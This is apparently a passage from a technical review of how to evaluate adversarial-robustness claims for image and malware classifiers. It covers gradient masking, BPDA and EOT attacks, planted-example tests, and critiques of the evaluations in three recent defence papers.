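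The fix was to compute the loss directly from the difference between the two scores. Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to observe this masking in classifiers without a defence, although Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks, which also showed it, were designed to save memory and not as a defence.

Failing the unlimited-budget test doesn't show how wrong the result is at a realistic budget. At 8/255, the repaired attack lowered accuracy from 30.4% to 0% on one network but left the other at 100%. Passing is also weak evidence that a surrogate works, because even a poor gradient can eventually ruin an image when the budget is unlimited. The same surrogate may miss most of the adversarial examples at 8/255.

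### Do more steps, restarts and draws still help?

The evaluator doubles the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number tried, the reported accuracy is too high. The evaluator does the same with random restarts, since Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all used only 20 to 40 steps and no repetitions. For a randomised defence, the evaluator also increases the number of EOT draws per step.

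A flat curve of accuracy against attack steps can mean that the attack has found all the adversarial examples there are, or that its gradient is useless. With the Hyperprior codec, accuracy stayed at about 79% through 400 steps, and only the noise-gradient control described earlier showed why.

### Does a simpler attack do better?

Each of the simpler attacks avoids some part of the gradient calculation, so it can succeed where a bad surrogate fails.

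Transferred examples are made on another model and need no gradient from the defence, so if they beat a white-box attack, the white-box gradients may be poor. Athalye and colleagues point to this warning in the designers' own results for thermometer encoding. Examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. The neural audio codecs in an earlier section showed the same reversal. However, a weak transfer attack is little evidence of robustness. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because they need a source model very similar to the target. They regard BPDA as a transfer attack that meets this condition, since its source model is almost identical to the defence.

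Random sampling means testing many random perturbations within the budget, and Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should also submit the unmodified image the same number of times. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a generative classifier of handwritten digits with random perturbations, and its accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand tries. They then found that the classifier's scores varied so much between runs that it mislabelled unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time, so the perturbations had contributed little to the drop.

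Gradient-free attacks search more cleverly while using only the model's outputs. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps changes that help, while HopSkipJump needs only the final label. An attacker can also estimate a gradient from loss values. With $M/2$ random noise vectors $\delta_j$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\left[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\right]\delta_j$$

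The estimator compares the loss at each pair of noisy images, which lie on opposite sides of the original, and moves the estimate towards the side with the higher loss. If some of the noisy images cross a jump, the estimate includes the jump's effect. With the eight-level rounding used earlier and noise of standard deviation 8/255, the average slope of the rounded value is 0.73 for a pixel at 0.40 and 1.48 for one at 0.48. The identity surrogate gives 1 for both, and the true derivative is 0 for both.

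Tramèr and colleagues used this idea against k-winners-take-all, with 20,000 noisy copies at each of 100 steps. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Their printed formula averages the gradients at the noisy images, but their text describes finite differences of the loss, as in the formula above. Averaging gradients would not work on a hard step such as rounding, because the gradient at each noisy image would be zero.

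One gradient-free attack needed two million evaluations per image, so researchers usually run such attacks with far fewer queries. With that limit, they do worse than a good gradient attack. A gradient attack is therefore suspect if a gradient-free attack outperforms it, but it may still be failing even when the gradient-free attack does worse.

Athalye and colleagues recommend combining, for each image, the results of all the attacks an evaluator runs, and counting the image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

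### Does fooling the relaxed model fool the real one?

This check applies whenever the attack replaces a hard step, or switches off part of the defence, in the forward pass. The evaluator runs every final image through both the altered model and the original, then counts how many images succeed on both, only on the altered model, only on the original, or on neither.

If many images fool only the relaxed model, the evaluator should make the relaxation steeper or use the real step in the forward pass. If few images fool either model, the evaluator should check the gradient or the loss function first. Agreement between the two models suggests that the surrogate's output is accurate, but only at the images the attack visited. Both models may have adversarial examples that the attack never reached, and only a proof, such as the MNIST certificate described earlier, can rule them out.

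### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a more formal test. They modify the defended model so that every tested image is certain to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack can find it. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Sample many points well inside the budget and at least one on its boundary, at distance ε.
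2. Run them all through the defended network and record the features just before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points from the boundary points without error. Skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Scale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original ones.
5. Attack the new two-class model, starting from the clean image.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, for comparison.

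Each boundary point is a known adversarial example for the new model, so a good attack should succeed nearly every time. Zimmermann and colleagues require a 95% success rate. Everything before the last layer stays the same, including any non-differentiable step, so the test also covers the surrogate used to approximate that step's gradient.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied their test, which checks whether an attack can find planted adversarial examples, to thirteen published defences. The original attacks failed the test on eleven, including thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all. The attacks that later broke those two defences passed. One failure led to a new break of a 2021 defence that used teacher-guided training. The original attack on it found only 4% of the planted examples, and the researchers discovered that the model's normalisation layers kept updating during the attack.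 After they fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all the planted examples and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

For defences that detect and reject adversarial inputs, there is also an inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should fail the other. On one detection defence, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack scored 99% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

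The evaluator has to adjust the test's difficulty because a class boundary very close to the planted point leaves the attack little room to succeed, while a distant one lets random search succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random search then does about as well, the attack has failed. On one defence, three attacks left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer planted examples, while the strongest still found all of them.

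The test wrongly passed two of the thirteen evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. Coarse rounding may also cause the test to skip images, because no last layer can separate the inner and boundary points if they all round to the same values. An evaluator should therefore report how many images the test skipped.

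### When a better surrogate is not the answer

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. This mistake is easy to make with BPDA because it is so simple to add. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence, including its preprocessing, and adding complexity only when that fails.

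An attacker can sometimes remove the operation that disrupts the gradients instead of approximating its derivative. One defence, based on error-correcting codes, applied $\log(\exp(y))$ to its outputs. This function returns $y$ unchanged, but computing it in two stages made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by deleting the function. Removal also works if a defence finely rounds a classifier's final scores, since an attack can compute its loss from the scores before rounding.

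In k-winners-take-all, the gradient existed but was informative over too small a region. Averaging over a wider region solved the problem without requiring a formula for the hard selection. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a smooth surrogate for the selection would also work.

In a third case the objective was wrong. A detector called *The Odds are Odd* adds noise to an input and rejects it if the class scores change suspiciously. Its designers tested it against PGD with EOT and reported a detection rate of 71.4%. PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, which is one of the patterns the detector detects. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised the input so that its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once they applied EOT to the new objective. A more accurate gradient of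 the old objective would have increased the model's confidence without making the examples harder to detect.

They conclude from such cases that evaluators cannot automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests that conclusion by asking AI agents to break published defences on their own. It treats making a defence differentiable as a separate stage, in which an agent would choose a surrogate. An evaluator can easily check that the resulting gradient is nonzero, but checking that it is useful is much harder. Breaking *The Odds are Odd* would require something different, because the difficulty there was choosing what to optimise.

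### Three recent claims

The next table compares the checks in three recent papers on new defences. The malware defence comes from *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025).

| Check | DRIFT | DIGN | Malware defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or gradient | Gradient size, finite differences, loss surface | Agreement between gradients | Bound on gradient variance, without figures |
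| Unlimited budget | No | No | No |
| Several budgets, informed attack | 1/255 to 8/255 | No | No |
| More steps, same attack | No | No | No |
| More EOT draws | 5, 10 and 20 | 5 to 30 | No |
| Attack made on the undefended model | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient-free attack | Square, defence unknown to attacker | Square, informed | Square and HopSkipJump |
| Planted example | No | No | No |

*DRIFT* places four small filters in front of a classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Training makes the filters' gradients point in different directions so that an attack on one filter doesn't transfer to the others. At a budget of 4/255, the paper reports 60.19% accuracy for its ResNet under BPDA with EOT, compared with 0% for JPEG compression. But the filters are differentiable, so BPDA is unnecessary. EOT with exact gradients reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 53.78%, and was also stronger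 than BPDA's identity approximation on the other three classifiers. The comparison therefore uses a surrogate that suits JPEG better than DRIFT.

The number of draws matters more. The main results use five per step. On a vision transformer, accuracy fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty, and the paper tests no larger number. Five draws miss at least one of the four filters about 77% of the time. If the choice of filter is the only random step, as the description suggests, an attacker can instead average the gradients through all four, which gives the exact expectation with less computation than five draws.

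DRIFT clearly passes one comparison. Its accuracy was 76.19% on adversarial examples made on the undefended ResNet, higher than under the informed attack, which should be the stronger of the two.

Its finite-difference test is much less informative. The paper compares the surrogate gradient's predicted slope with the measured slope along random directions of length 1, and reports median differences of 0.005 to 0.008. The typical gradient has length 1.67 spread over 150,528 pixel values, so its slope along a random direction is only about $1.67/\sqrt{150528}=0.004$. The differences are as large as the slopes, so a surrogate that always returned zero might have scored about as well. Measuring along the gradient's own direction would test the surrogate properly, because the expected slope there is 1.67.

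The loss surface also covers too small a region. It extends 3/255 along each of two such directions, about one five-hundredth of the distance to a corner of the perturbation budget. The surface is smooth in that region, but an attack moves much further.

*DIGN* adds random noise to an image, smooths it with 50 passes of an edge-preserving filter, and classifies it with an adversarially trained network that contains small extra modules. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where clean accuracy is 82.31%:

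| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Exact, 20 draws per step | 79.57% |
| PGD with a margin loss, 100 steps | Exact, 20 draws per step | 78.26% |
| BPDA, 20 steps | Identity for the filter, noise switched off | 75.81% |
| Square, 5,000 queries | None | 75.69% |

The BPDA attack removed the noise from its forward pass, and the paper then tested the resulting images on the complete random defence, as the check on relaxed models requires. BPDA and the gradient-free Square attack both did nearly four points better than PGD with exact gradients, a gap several times the variation between training runs. This is the second warning sign. The paper presents the similar results of BPDA and Square as further support for the defence, but they also suggest that the exact gradient is not the most useful one for attacking it.

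The paper's measurements offer a possible reason. Without the filter, gradients from different noise draws have an average cosine similarity of only 0.00095. If the gradients are about equally long, their shared part makes up about 0.1% of their squared length. After averaging 30 draws, the remaining noise still has about 35 times the squared length of the shared part, and it would take roughly 1,000 draws to make the two equal. PGD averages out some of this noise over its steps, but there are only 20 of them. The filtered model's accuracy levelled off after ten draws, which could mean either that the attack had converged or that it needed many more draws to make a difference.

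Switching the noise off avoids the averaging problem, which may be why BPDA did better with a single gradient per step. A natural next test would be a longer BPDA run with the noise on and many more draws. Another would be to compute the gradient through fewer filter passes, a shortcut that worked well against 50 rounds of JPEG compression.

The malware defence works on 2,381 numerical features of a program file instead of pixels. It rounds them to eight, six or four bits, more coarsely when the model is less certain, and also uses a second set of features for uncertain files. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi used a straight-through estimator for the rounding and EOT with ten draws for the uncertainty estimate. They report attack success rates, so higher numbers mean a weaker defence.

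| Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| AutoPGD | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| BPDA with EOT | Not reported | 31.5% |
| Square | Not reported | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump | Not reported | 18.7% |

The gradient-free attacks did worse than the gradient attacks, so that control shows no sign of a failed approximation. But BPDA with EOT, which Chaudhary and Doppalpudi call the strongest adaptive attempt, did worse than ordinary PGD. It used at most 50 queries per file, and they don't give its budget, so the run may have been too short or its budget too small. The one-step attack had three times the budget of PGD, which makes those two results hard to compare.

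Chaudhary and Doppalpudi interpret the similar success rates as evidence of robustness rather than gradient masking. Yet they credit the defence's performance against the optimisation attack to "gradient disruption" from the rounding, which would be a form of masking. In their table, the defence's relative improvement is smallest against that attack. Rerunning all the attacks at the same budget, with more steps for BPDA, would show whether the reversal persists.
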